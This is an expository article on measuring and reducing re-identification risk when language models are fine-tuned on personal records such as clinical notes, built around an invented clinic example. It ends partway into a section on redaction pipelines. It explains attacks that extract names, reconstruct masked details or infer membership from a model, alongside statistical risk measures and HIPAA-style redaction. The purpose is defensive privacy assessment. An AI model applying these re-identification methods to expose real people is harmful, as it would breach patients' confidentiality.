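# Re-identification risk in fine-tuned language models: how far statistical disclosure control applies, and where redaction fails

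## What counts as disclosure when a fine-tuned model answers questions

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to judge and reduce the chance that released data or results reveal information about a person. Agencies have traditionally applied it to tables of counts and totals, and to microdata, which are files with one row of answers for each respondent. An agency wants to publish as much detail as it can but has promised respondents confidentiality, so it looks for a release that keeps the risk acceptably low and the data still useful. Under most definitions of disclosure risk, as Skinner (2009) notes in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, an agency can reduce the risk to zero only by releasing nothing.

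A language model fine-tuned on personal records, such as clinical notes or e-mails, is a newer kind of release. Skinner describes three parties to a disclosure problem: the respondent who supplies the data, the agency that collects them and publishes results, and a hypothetical intruder who uses those results to find out about the respondent. For a fine-tuned model, the respondent is the person a record describes, the agency is whoever trains the model and opens it to queries, and the intruder, or attacker, is someone who sends those queries.

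In an invented example, a clinic fine-tunes a language model on discharge letters so that its doctors can draft new letters faster. It uses 10,000 letters, one per patient, from a population of 100,000 patients. One letter is about a beekeeper from a small village who has a rare disease. Before training, the clinic masks his name but keeps his occupation, village and diagnosis.

Whether the beekeeper is safe depends on who the attacker is. Disclosure control therefore begins with an attack scenario, a stated assumption about who attacks, what they know, what access they have and what they want. In one scenario, a neighbour knows the beekeeper's trade and wants to learn his diagnosis. In another, a stranger who has never heard of him collects whatever names the model produces. A model could withstand the stranger's attack and still reveal the diagnosis to the neighbour.

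### Identity, attribute and membership

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer, Franconi and colleagues, 2024), a manual by specialists from European statistical offices and universities, defines disclosure broadly, as someone learning something new about another person or organisation through released data. It then classifies disclosures by what the attacker learns.

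In identity disclosure, an attacker links a released record to a named person. This happens if the clinic's model reproduces the masked letter almost word for word and a reader from the next village realises whose letter it is. In attribute disclosure, an attacker learns a fact about a person, with or without finding that person's record. This happens if the neighbour asks the model about a beekeeper from the village and it names the disease. Attribute disclosure often follows identity disclosure. Skinner gives the example of a table of deaths by area and cause. A reader who knows that a certain person has died may recognise that person in a cell with a count of one, and then read off the cause.

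An attacker can also learn a confidential fact about someone without identifying their record. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, points out that several records may fit the target equally well and all contain the same confidential fact. If the village had three beekeepers, all patients with the same disease, the neighbour would learn the diagnosis without knowing which letter was whose.

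Membership disclosure, in which an attacker learns that a person's record was in the data, became important only with machine learning. An employer who finds out that the beekeeper's letter was among the 10,000 knows that the beekeeper has been in hospital. The harm depends on the collection. If the clinic had treated only the rare disease, membership would reveal the diagnosis, even if no letter named the disease. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives addiction treatment programmes as a case where the context alone is confidential.

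Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that identity and membership disclosure violate privacy only when they lead to the disclosure of a confidential attribute. This view suits a census, where membership is no secret because everyone is included. It suits hospital records less well, since many patients would consider the stay itself confidential.

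A person may also be able to deny a match. The clinic's letters cover one patient in ten, so an attacker who finds a letter that fits the target may have found somebody else with the same characteristics. Domingo-Ferrer treats this deniability as a real protection, and for most patients it is. It does little for a population unique, a person whose combination of characteristics is shared by nobody else in the population. If an attacker knows that the village has only one beekeeper, there is no other candidate for a letter about a beekeeper from that village.

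A description singles out one person through its identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or social security number, identifies a person by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with others. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite an estimate that five-digit postal code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the United States population; Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, cite a range of 63% to 87%. The region has a number of beekeepers and the village has a few hundred residents, but only one man in the village is a beekeeper.

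A statistician can go through the columns of a data file and decide which ones an outsider might know, although any variable could serve as a quasi-identifier, according to the World Bank's guide *Measuring Risk*. A discharge letter has no columns to check, and a remark about the patient's hives or a description of his appearance can help identify him just as a postal code can.

### What would hold without the beekeeper's letter

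Some of what the neighbour could work out with the model's help is not disclosure. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues explain why in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that his risk of cancer is raised. The studies did not violate his privacy, because researchers had reached the finding before he was born. Bun and colleagues argue that if such an inference counted as a breach, science itself would be an attack on privacy.

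The same reasoning gives a test for the clinic. Suppose many of the letters describe beekeepers with sting allergies, and the neighbour infers from the model's answers that this beekeeper probably has one too. The clinic then retrains the model without his letter, on the other 9,999. If the answer stays the same, the neighbour has drawn a general inference from a pattern among beekeepers. Otherwise, the neighbour has learned something from the man's own letter.

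Experimenters who skip such a comparison can mistake a guess based on general patterns for a disclosure from the training records. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, examined attacks that use a trained model to guess a missing sensitive value, such as a patient's ethnicity. They compared these attacks with imputation, which fills gaps from general patterns without access to the model. The earlier attacks they tested revealed no more about the training records than imputation did. Their own attack, which used the model's internal workings, picked out some records that imputation missed.

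There is a reasonable objection to drawing the line here. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who holds that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows a more accurate guess about an individual, even one who was not in the training data. An insurer that uses the clinic's model to guess people's allergies may well harm some who were never the clinic's patients. But methods that protect records cannot prevent this harm, because the model can make the same general inference when any single letter is left out or protected. Preventing it requires restricting what the model may learn or how people may use it.

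The line is also harder to see in rare cases. A model can learn a pattern from a hundred letters about beekeepers that would remain if any one letter were removed from the training data. But if only one patient is a beekeeper from a particular village with a particular disease, any link the model learns among the three comes from a single letter and would be lost if that letter were removed.

### A model without rows

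The statistical definition of identity disclosure requires a released record, and a language model does not contain records in the usual sense. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), the joint body of the European Union's data protection authorities, observed that AI models usually hold no records that anyone could isolate or link directly, only parameters, which are numbers that represent probabilistic relationships in the training data. However, personal data may remain what the board calls "absorbed" in those parameters, and people may be able to extract that data.

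Next-token probabilities explain how. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and starting over. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens w₁ to wₙ is the product of the steps:

Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

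Developers first train a base model on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection and adjusts the parameters to make the word sequences in that collection more probable.

Suppose the name of the rare disease consists of three tokens, and someone prompts the model with the start of a sentence about what a beekeeper from the village suffers from. The base model might assign the three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.0004, or one chance in 2,500. After fine-tuning, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.34. The model now completes the sentence correctly about one time in three, though it contains no row about the beekeeper. Attributing the rise to his letter would also require the probability from a model fine-tuned on only the other 9,999 letters. If that probability stayed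 near 0.0004, the model fine-tuned on all 10,000 would have memorized his letter, meaning that it retained specific training content beyond general patterns in the data.

Regulators have disagreed about whether language models store personal data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded in July 2024 that they do not, even if a chatbot that runs on one can output such data. The EDPB declined to treat all such models as anonymous and asked for a case-by-case assessment. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. This disagreement matters less for disclosure than it may seem, because disclosure is defined by what somebody learns from the release, and the neighbour learns the diagnosis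 whether or not the model counts as storing it.

How much an attacker can observe depends on the access the operator grants. Some interfaces return only text. Others also return the probabilities of a few tokens, usually the most likely ones, and a fully open interface returns the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Lukas and colleagues assume an attacker who can see all of these probabilities but not the model's parameters.

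A strongly memorized fact will show up at any level of access. At a probability of 0.34, someone who reads ten completions should see the disease about three times. The level of access matters more when memorization is weaker. If fine-tuning had raised the probability only from 0.0004 to 0.004, the disease would appear in about four completions out of a thousand, and a short list of likely tokens would probably omit it. Someone with all the probabilities could measure the tenfold rise with a few queries to each model.

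### Three attackers

Lukas and colleagues distinguish attackers by what information they have before their first query. They ran their experiments on models fine-tuned on court cases, e-mails and health-care reviews.

In extraction, the attacker has none of the training text and tries to get the model to output names, addresses or other identifying details from it. The attacker's score is the share of all such details in the training data that they recover. If the clinic's model output a patient's name, this would show that the person appears in the letters, which is membership disclosure. It would also be attribute disclosure if membership implies an illness, as in Lukas and colleagues' example of a model trained on notes from cancer patients. The attacker still has to rule out that the name belongs to a doctor or a relative.

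In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from a record with a detail missing and uses the model to recover that detail. The kind of disclosure depends on what is missing. Recovering a name is identity disclosure, because it links a person to the record. Recovering a town or diagnosis in a sentence about a named person is attribute disclosure.

In inference from a candidate list, the attacker has the sentence and a set of possible answers that is assumed to include the right one. The attacker tries each candidate in the gap and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. This is again identity disclosure if the candidates are names, and attribute disclosure if they are diagnoses. The task is much easier for the model than producing the name unaided, because it only has to rank the right name above the rest. But a blind guess among twenty names is right one time in twenty,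 so only success beyond that rate counts as evidence of a leak.

In all three cases, Lukas and colleagues discard details that the base model already produced, such as a celebrity's name. This removes much public knowledge from the count. But this comparison is looser than leaving out one letter, because a fine-tuned model can also outperform its base model by learning general patterns in the new text.

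For the beekeeper, it matters a good deal whether the name was masked in the training data or only in the attacker's copy. In reconstruction, as Lukas and colleagues define it, the attacker has a sentence with a gap, but the model may have trained on the full version. The clinic masked the name before training, so if it caught every mention, the model did not learn the name from fine-tuning. But the letter still contained the diagnosis, the occupation and the village, and the neighbour can supply the name from memory.

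The clinic could try to protect the beekeeper in three ways. Following the practice of statistical agencies, it could specify an attacker, estimate how often that attacker would succeed, and release the model if the estimate is low enough. It could redact the letters before training, deleting or masking whatever identifies him so that the model has nothing identifying to repeat. Or it could train the model with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one letter can change the probability of any output, whatever the attacker already knows.

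## Risk as the success of a specified attacker

For a statistical agency, risk is the chance that a particular attacker succeeds against a particular release in a particular setting. The same 10,000 letters carry a higher risk on a public website than in a secure research centre, where staff check what leaves. The clinic can estimate each risk before it releases anything. If one is too high, it can remove detail or restrict access and then estimate again.

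The main argument for this approach is that decisions about release need evidence of what somebody could actually do. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, describe a request for detailed abortion statistics that the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, made to the Department of Health in 2005. The department withheld all counts from one to nine because it was concerned about attribute disclosure. In 2011 the High Court found that the figures were not personal data. The department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could re-identify individuals from them was an important factor. Withholding every small count can keep useful information from the public without protecting anybody.

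### The attacker's decision

In the late 1980s Duncan and Lambert, in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, modelled the attacker as someone who must decide whether to claim a match. The attacker gives each released record i a probability pᵢ of belonging to the target. A false match costs the attacker an amount a. Giving up costs b if the target's record was in the release after all. Claiming the likeliest match is worthwhile only if

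a × (1 − max pᵢ) < b × Σ pᵢ

The left side is the expected loss from claiming the match. The right side is the expected loss from giving up, because the probabilities add up to the chance that the release includes the target. An agency has little influence over a and b, but it can lower the probabilities by withholding data or releasing coarser data.

The probabilities also depend on what the attacker knows. For a stranger who cannot tell residents apart, each letter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to any resident he picks. An insider who knows all the target's quasi-identifiers can discard the letters that do not fit. Each remaining letter then has a probability of 1/F of being the target's, where F is the number of residents who fit the description. The beekeeper is a population unique, so F is 1.

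Someone who wants to discredit the clinic loses little by making a false claim, so they may announce a match even when the evidence for it is very weak. Lambert later separated the risk of a match from the harm it does, in *Measures of Disclosure Risk and Harm* (1993), because a false match can also hurt the person named. In *Statistical disclosure risk* (2012), Skinner argues that statisticians are best suited to assessing the potential for disclosure, and that they can leave the attacker's decisions out of that assessment as long as their definition of potential properly accounts for the attacks that might occur. Most measures in use leave those decisions out and estimate only how likely a match is to be correct.

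Duncan and Lambert's framework can also include a broader definition from the statistician Tore Dalenius, who held that disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could without it. This definition later became central to the dispute over absolute and relative risk.

### Counting the people who fit

The simplest measure of risk is the number of people in a file who fit the same description. A file is k-anonymous if each person in it shares a combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Agencies usually achieve this by making details coarser. *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (Antoniou, Dossena and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fictitious hospital file in which three men aged 50, 53 and 55 with different postcodes become three men aged 50 to 55 from one postcode district.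 An attacker who knows that John Doe is among them can only guess which one he is, with a one in three chance of being right. In general, the chance is at most 1/k.

Antoniou and colleagues report limits on this probability for medical data in the United States and Canada. The limit is 0.33 for a highly trusted recipient, which corresponds to groups of about three patients, and between 0.05 and 0.09 for a public release, which corresponds to groups of roughly 11 to 20.

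An attacker who obtains only part of a file succeeds almost as often as one who has the whole file. Some members of the target's group will be missing, but the attacker also has fewer wrong records to choose from. For a group of size k, Antoniou and colleagues' formula reduces to 1/k multiplied by the probability that at least one member of the group is in the attacker's portion. If each group has five members and the attacker has half of the file, the attacker succeeds about 19% of the time, compared with 20% with the whole file.

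Whether to count the people in the file or the people in the population depends on what the attacker knows about membership. Suppose 20 residents fit the description of a retired teacher of a certain age from the main town, and two of them have letters in the clinic's collection. Specialists in health data distinguish three scenarios:

- In the prosecutor scenario, the attacker knows that a particular teacher was a patient. He has two letters to choose from and is right half the time.
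- In the journalist scenario, the attacker does not know who was a patient and wants to put a name to any letter at all. Each of the two letters has 20 candidates, so the chance is 1 in 20.
- In the marketer scenario, the attacker matches the whole collection against a population register and cares only about how many matches are right. The measure is the average of 1/F over all the letters.

Gerhard Paass published simulations with similar attackers in 1988. Tudor and colleagues describe them as a public prosecutor looking for a businessman's property data and a journalist trying to attach an arbitrary record to a citizen. The difference between the two shows why membership matters even when it is not embarrassing. An attacker who learns that the teacher was a patient improves their odds from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2.

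### Unique in the letters, unique in the population

The journalist and marketer scenarios require F, which an agency with only a sample does not know. A letter may be the only one of its kind among the 10,000 (a sample unique) even if a dozen residents outside the collection fit it equally well.

Agencies have used two measures of uniqueness, the share of the population that is unique and the share of sample uniques that are also population uniques. Skinner and Elliot (2002), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, find both too optimistic because they ignore people who share their characteristics with one or two others. An attacker could still match these people correctly half or a third of the time. Both are also hard to estimate from a small sample without strong assumptions about the population.

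Skinner and Elliot propose the probability that a unique match is correct. Their attacker draws a resident at random, looks for letters with the same combination of quasi-identifiers, and repeats this until exactly one letter fits. The measure, θ, is the chance that the letter is really about that resident:

θ = number of sample-unique combinations / number of residents who have one of those combinations

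The clinic can count the top line. The bottom line includes residents outside the collection, but the pairs among the letters give an indication of how many there are. Let π be the share of residents in the sample. If F residents share a combination, and each enters the sample independently with probability π, then

Pr(exactly one in the sample) = F π (1 − π)^(F−1)

Pr(exactly two in the sample) = ½ F (F − 1) π² (1 − π)^(F−2)

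Multiplying the probability of a pair by 2(1 − π)/π gives F − 1 times the probability of a sample unique. F − 1 is the number of doubles that a sample unique has outside the sample. So if n₂ combinations occur exactly twice among the letters, 2(1 − π)n₂/π estimates the total number of these doubles. Adding the n₁ sample uniques themselves gives the bottom line, and multiplying top and bottom by π gives Skinner and Elliot's estimate:

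θ̂ = πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂)

The clinic could get the same answer by simulation. It would take out one letter at random, put it back with probability π, and look for a unique match. The match is correct if the letter was unique and was put back, and false if the letter belonged to a pair and stayed out, because only the other letter in the pair remains.

Suppose 600 of the clinic's letters are unique and 500 combinations occur twice. With π = 0.1, the estimate is 60 / (60 + 900), or 6.25%. An attacker who finds a unique match would be wrong about 15 times out of 16.

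Skinner and Elliot tested the formula on 1991 census records for about 450,000 people in one area of Great Britain, where they could calculate the true risk. They used age, sex, marital status, ethnic group, economic status and country of birth, which allow 4.3 million combinations. The true risk averaged 4.3% for samples containing 2% of the population, 10.5% for samples containing 5%, and 19.9% for samples containing 10%. On average the estimates were within 0.1 percentage points of these values. An agency could therefore use the estimates to compare versions of a file, or require the upper end of a confidence interval to stay below a limit such as 10%.

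The formula's accuracy depends on how people enter the sample. Skinner and Elliot construct an extreme case in which two people share a combination only if they belong to the same household, and the sample includes whole households. Every unique match is then correct, but the estimate can be close to zero because the formula treats each pair in the sample as a sign of more doubles outside it. The clinic has a related problem because people become patients through illness, not random selection.

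An average can also hide a match that is certain. The clinic's 6.25% implies that its 600 unique combinations belong to about 9,600 residents, an average of 16 each, but the beekeeper's combination belongs only to him. Suppose the only two unique letters were his and that of a woman whose description fits 31 residents. θ would again be 6.25% (2/32). But an attacker who picked one of the two letters at random, and then searched the population for somebody who fits, would be right about 52% of the time, because the search would always be right for the beekeeper and right one time in 31 for the woman. This attacker starts from a letter, whereas θ measures the success of one who starts from a resident.

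Agencies therefore estimate a risk for each record as well. The software μ-ARGUS estimates the expected value of 1/F given the data, and Elamir and Skinner (2006), in *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata*, interpret such a measure as the probability that an observed match is correct. The beekeeper is an extreme case, and according to *Microdata*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, the different estimation methods generally give similar answers for such cases, though specialists do not agree on which method is best.

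In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye used an incomplete sample to model how personal attributes vary together, then used the model to estimate how likely a specific person is to be unique in the whole population. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset. A small sample therefore offers little deniability to people with such detailed records. The figure assumes an attacker who has correct values for all 15 attributes.

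### Matching on imperfect details

Attackers often have some details wrong. The neighbour may misjudge the beekeeper's age, or the letter may call him retired. Record linkage, the practice of matching records that may contain errors, accounts for this by weighing each detail. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) uses two probabilities for each detail: m, the chance that it agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they do not. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the weight of a match, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

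Invented values for the beekeeper show how this works:

| Detail | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Village | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −4.3 |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −5.6 |

If all three agree, the weights add up to 23, so this agreement is about 8.4 million times more likely for a true match than for a false one. The attacker began with odds of 1 to 99,999 that the letter was about this particular resident, and now has odds of about 84 to 1, a probability of 99%. If the age disagrees, the total is 11.8 and the probability is only 3%. The calculation assumes that the details are independent, but often they are not. For example, a village may have many beekeepers because it lies near heathland. In *Assessing Disclosure Risk for Record Linkage*, Skinner defines the risk from this kind of attack as the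 probability that a match is correct, the same quantity as in the simpler case of exact matching.

Judging each record separately can be misleading. Duncan and Lambert give an example with two people and one attribute. The attacker expects a value of about 1.65 for the target and 12.18 for the other person, with a wide margin for both. If the agency releases one of the two records at random and its value is 7, the attacker gives it only a 13% chance of being the target's. But suppose the agency releases both, and the other value is 20. That is even less plausible for the target. If f₁ and f₂ are the attacker's probability densities for the target and the other person,

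Pr(7 is the target's value) = f₁(7)f₂(20) / [f₁(7)f₂(20) + f₂(7)f₁(20)] = 0.89

The record with the 7 has not changed, but the probability that it belongs to the target has risen from 13% to 89% because the attacker could compare it with another record. Jerome Reiter extended this framework in *Estimating Risks of Identification Disclosure in Microdata* (2005). His attacker may know how the agency has coarsened or swapped the data or added noise to it, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each record belongs to the target.

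A matching technique that works among a few hundred people may fail across a whole region, where more people resemble the target. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye derived a two-parameter formula for how the share of people a technique identifies correctly changes as the population grows. The formula closely fitted 476 curves, including some for techniques based on machine learning. An agency can use it to estimate from a small experiment how well a technique would work in a population it cannot test.

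### When the match is uncertain but the diagnosis is not

A k-anonymous file can still reveal a diagnosis. In Antoniou and colleagues' fictitious file, anonymized with k = 3, one group consists of three women aged 60 to 65 from the same postcode district, all of whom have cancer. Someone trying to pick out one woman's record has a one in three chance of choosing correctly, but will learn that she has cancer whichever record they choose.

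A criterion called l-diversity addresses this by requiring variety in the sensitive values within each group. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Martin, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) illustrates its effect with a group of five men, of whom two have flu, two have lung cancer and one has mumps. Alice, a neighbour, knows that Ed is one of the five, so for her the probability that he has lung cancer is 2/5. She remembers that he had mumps as a child and rules it out, which raises the probability to 1/2. If she also learns that he does not have flu, she can be certain that he has lung cancer. Under l-diversity, the l most common values in each group must be about equally frequent, so an attacker has to rule out at least l − 1 of them to be sure of a person's value.

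But people know other kinds of things about their neighbours. Charlie, another of the five men, is married to Hannah, who belongs to a group of five women, two of whom have flu. Alice knows that Hannah has had a flu shot and Charlie has not, so she reasons that if Hannah has flu, Charlie must have it too. There are 25 equally likely ways to pair a man's diagnosis with a woman's, and Alice can exclude the six in which Hannah has flu and Charlie does not. Charlie has flu in 10 of the remaining 19, so Alice's estimate of the probability that he has flu rises from 40% to 53%, although she has not ruled out any disease for him.

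A publisher cannot list everything that neighbours might know. Martin and colleagues limit how many facts an attacker has, where each fact is an if-then statement like Alice's. They then calculate the highest probability that an attacker with any set of that many facts could assign to a patient having a particular disease. For this table and a single fact, the maximum is the 10/19 in Charlie's case. The number of facts must be limited because an attacker who knows every patient's disease except one can work out the last from any table that lists all the diseases.

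Agencies usually make a different worst-case assumption. The scenario in *Microdata* assumes that the attacker has an accurate register of the whole population, so the true risk should be no higher than the estimate. But it also assumes that the attacker knows nothing beyond the register. That second assumption is not cautious, because it leaves out attackers like the neighbour, who has seen the beekeeper limp and knows when the ambulance came.

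Some researchers assume a maximum-knowledge attacker, who has both the complete original file and the protected one, and tries to match their records. This avoids guessing what an attacker already knows and is a hard test of how well a method disguises records. But such an attacker has nothing left to learn about any patient, so a successful match does not show that someone with less information could harm a patient.

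### Tests with real people

An agency can also ask people to try to identify individuals in its data. The UK's Office for National Statistics did so before it published detailed tables from the 2011 census, some for areas with as few as 100 residents. The office had swapped a small share of households with similar ones from other places, so a count of one in a table might represent somebody from elsewhere. Government policy required "sufficient uncertainty" about such counts, and nobody knew how much uncertainty the swapping created in practice.

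Tudor and colleagues recruited staff and contractors of the office, because only people with security clearance could see the tables. The testers could use any public information. They looked for themselves, people they knew and people they had found in public sources, and they also started from cells in the tables and tried to name the people in them. They stated how confident they were in each claim. Because swapping had produced some of the apparent disclosures, a single correct claim did not count as a failure. Tudor and colleagues instead measured the percentage of claims that were correct, and they took sufficient uncertainty to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should be wrong. The office used the results to check its outputs and review the design of its tables.

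They also recount attacks on other data. In one test, students matched an offender named on a local news site to a profile in the Ministry of Justice's records of reoffending. The offender was not unique in the data, but the match still allowed deductions about the offender's record, and the ministry released the data in a more aggregated form. Researchers from the University of Texas compared film ratings released by Netflix with public reviews by a few dozen people on the Internet Movie Database, and identified two of the users.

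These tests can reveal routes to re-identification that no formula includes, such as a local news site. They are much better at proving a risk than at ruling one out, because somebody with more time or a closer acquaintance with the target may succeed where the testers failed. The census test also covered only publicly available information and what a tester might personally know, not private databases such as those a business might hold.

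### A guarantee for released documents

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) attaches a statistical guarantee to attacks on text. The auditor starts with documents whose subjects they know. For each document, an automated attacker, which may use a language model to extract clues, ranks a pool of candidates and assigns them probabilities. The auditor then scores the document by adding up the probabilities assigned to the true person and to everyone ranked at least as high. A low score means that the attacker ranked the true person near the top.

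With 100 documents and a target of 95%, the auditor takes the 96th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new document, the auditor scores each candidate as if that person were the true subject, and lists every candidate whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new document comes from the same process as the other 100, its true subject's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 101. The chance that the list includes the true subject is therefore at least 96/101, however good or bad the attacker's probabilities are.

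Huang and colleagues tried the method on 1,268 anonymized court cases. When the attacker's candidate profiles contained only metadata, the typical list included all 1,268 cases. When the profiles contained keywords from the cases, the typical list had one entry, and the attacker's first guess was right 97% of the time. The released text was the same both times, which supports the scenario-based view that risk depends on the attack scenario as well as the text.

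Huang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could withhold or further redact documents whose lists are too short. However, a long list doesn't necessarily mean low risk. In one experiment with descriptions of fictional people, the typical list had about 170 of some 400 names, yet the attacker's first guess was right half the time, far more often than the 1 in 170 that the list's length might suggest. Lists can be this long because they have to include the right person in 95% of cases, and a few hard documents can raise the cut-off for all of them.

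The guarantee is also an average over documents, so the 5% of failures could occur mostly among unusual patients. It no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. For a collection of blog posts, the lists included the true author 94% of the time when the attacker's profiles drew on ten posts per author in both calibration and testing. When Huang and colleagues kept the cut-off but tested with profiles based on one post per author, the figure fell to 83.5%. A new prompt or attacking model also requires a new calibration.

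### What a fine-tuned model lacks

The clinic could apply all these measures to its letters, once somebody had coded the occupations, villages and other details. But the 6.25% would be the risk of publishing the letters, and the clinic wants to publish a model.

| Measure | What it needs | What is missing with a model |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity and l-diversity | Records in groups, a list of quasi-identifiers and a list of sensitive values | The model releases no groups of records, and any remark in a letter could act as a quasi-identifier |
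| Probability that a unique match is correct | Counts of unique and paired combinations, and a known sampling fraction | The clinic knows the fraction for its letters, but generated text is not a sample of them |
| Match weights and Bayesian matching | A record to compare, and error rates for each detail | Details in an answer may come from several letters or from none, and error rates can change with the prompt |
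| Conformal auditing | A fixed document, a pool of candidates and comparable documents with known subjects | Each prompt can produce a new text, which may have no true subject |
| Intruder testing | People, time and something to attack | Nothing essential: testers can query the model, though they cannot try every prompt |

The biggest change to the calculation is that the attacker no longer starts with the record. An attacker with a published file already has the beekeeper's letter and only needs to work out whose it is, but an attacker with a model must first get the model to output something from the letter and then judge whether the output is genuine. The first step may fail, which would make the risk lower than the figure for the letters. How often it succeeds depends on what the model has memorized, which none of these measures estimates.

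Duncan and Lambert considered a partial parallel to the second step, in which an agency mixes artificial records into a file. Suppose ten people in the original data fit the target's description, six released records match it, and the attacker expects four of the six to be artificial. The probability that any given match is the target's record falls from 1/10 to 1/30. Letters that a model invents could protect patients in a similar way. But unlike the agency, which decides how many artificial records to add, the clinic does not know what share of the model's answers will be invented. That share may be smallest for the prompts that describe a real patient most closely.

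Duncan and Lambert deliberately did not analyse databases that answer a series of queries. Attackers use different strategies against these databases than against a fixed file. The clinic's model works the same way as such a database, since the neighbour can ask about a beekeeper, read the answer, and use it to choose the next question.

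## The case for removing identifiers

Redaction makes it less important to know what a model has memorized. If the clinic deletes a name before training, the model never trains on it, so the protection holds however many questions an attacker asks and whatever attacks researchers invent later. A risk estimate that assumes a particular attacker gives no such assurance, because another attacker may be more capable.

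As a narrow exception, a model can sometimes work out a deleted name from the words around it. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that greets a masked recipient and then praises the homepage johndoe.com. Even a model that had never trained on the e-mail would probably guess John Doe. The clinic can prevent this by deleting web addresses too.

Redaction is also easy to check. Staff can read a sample of redacted letters and count the names that the software missed. If it misses 1% of names, a random sample of 300 names has only about a 5% chance of containing no misses (0.99³⁰⁰), so finding none is good evidence of a lower rate. Redaction can be fast as well. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026), the language model chosen for redaction took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note on a single workstation. At that speed, 10,000 short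 notes would take just over an hour, and no text would leave the building.

### A list fixed by law

American law gives redaction an official standard. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) includes a method called Safe Harbor, which requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), issued by the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets them out. They apply to patients and to their relatives, employers and household members:

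- names
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a postal code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents
- dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, e-mail addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers, and the identifying numbers of vehicles and devices
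- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Once the hospital meets both conditions, the privacy rule no longer restricts what it does with the records. The rule allows an expert to certify instead that the risk of identification is very small, but NCVHS (2017), a federal advisory committee on health data, called Safe Harbor the most commonly used approach.

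The department wanted hospitals to have a simple method that gave them certainty. When it published the rule in the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal, it said it had considered setting a maximum probability of identification, such as 0.01, but had decided that such precision was premature for what it called the "art" of de-identification.

Even so, the department based part of the list on statistics about population uniques. Census Bureau simulations had shown that the share of people with a unique combination of characteristics falls as an area's population grows, but changes little beyond a certain size. That size was about 20,000 residents with six demographic variables, 50,000 with ten and 80,000 with fifteen. The department chose 20,000 because it expected few such variables to remain after a hospital had removed the listed identifiers.

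Safe Harbor would remove the beekeeper's village as well as his name, while the clinic plans to mask only his name. If the region has 20 beekeepers, his occupation would then fit 20 people instead of one. The Safe Harbor list does not name occupations, but an unusual one can fall under the last category or the actual-knowledge condition. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record describes them as a former president of the state university.

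Critics object that people can still re-identify some records after this treatment. Deven McGraw, then a privacy official at HHS, answered in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the standard had never aimed for zero risk. It requires that there be no reasonable likelihood that a recipient could re-identify the data.

Removing identifiers thoroughly also has a legal benefit in Europe. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation exempts truly anonymized data. The regulation still covers pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names but somebody could link the codes back to people.

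### How a redaction pipeline works

The first step is to find the identifiers. Rules can match a telephone number by its pattern or a surname against a list. A model trained for named-entity recognition labels words by their context, which helps when a surname such as Young is also an ordinary word. A general language model can follow written instructions about what to look for.

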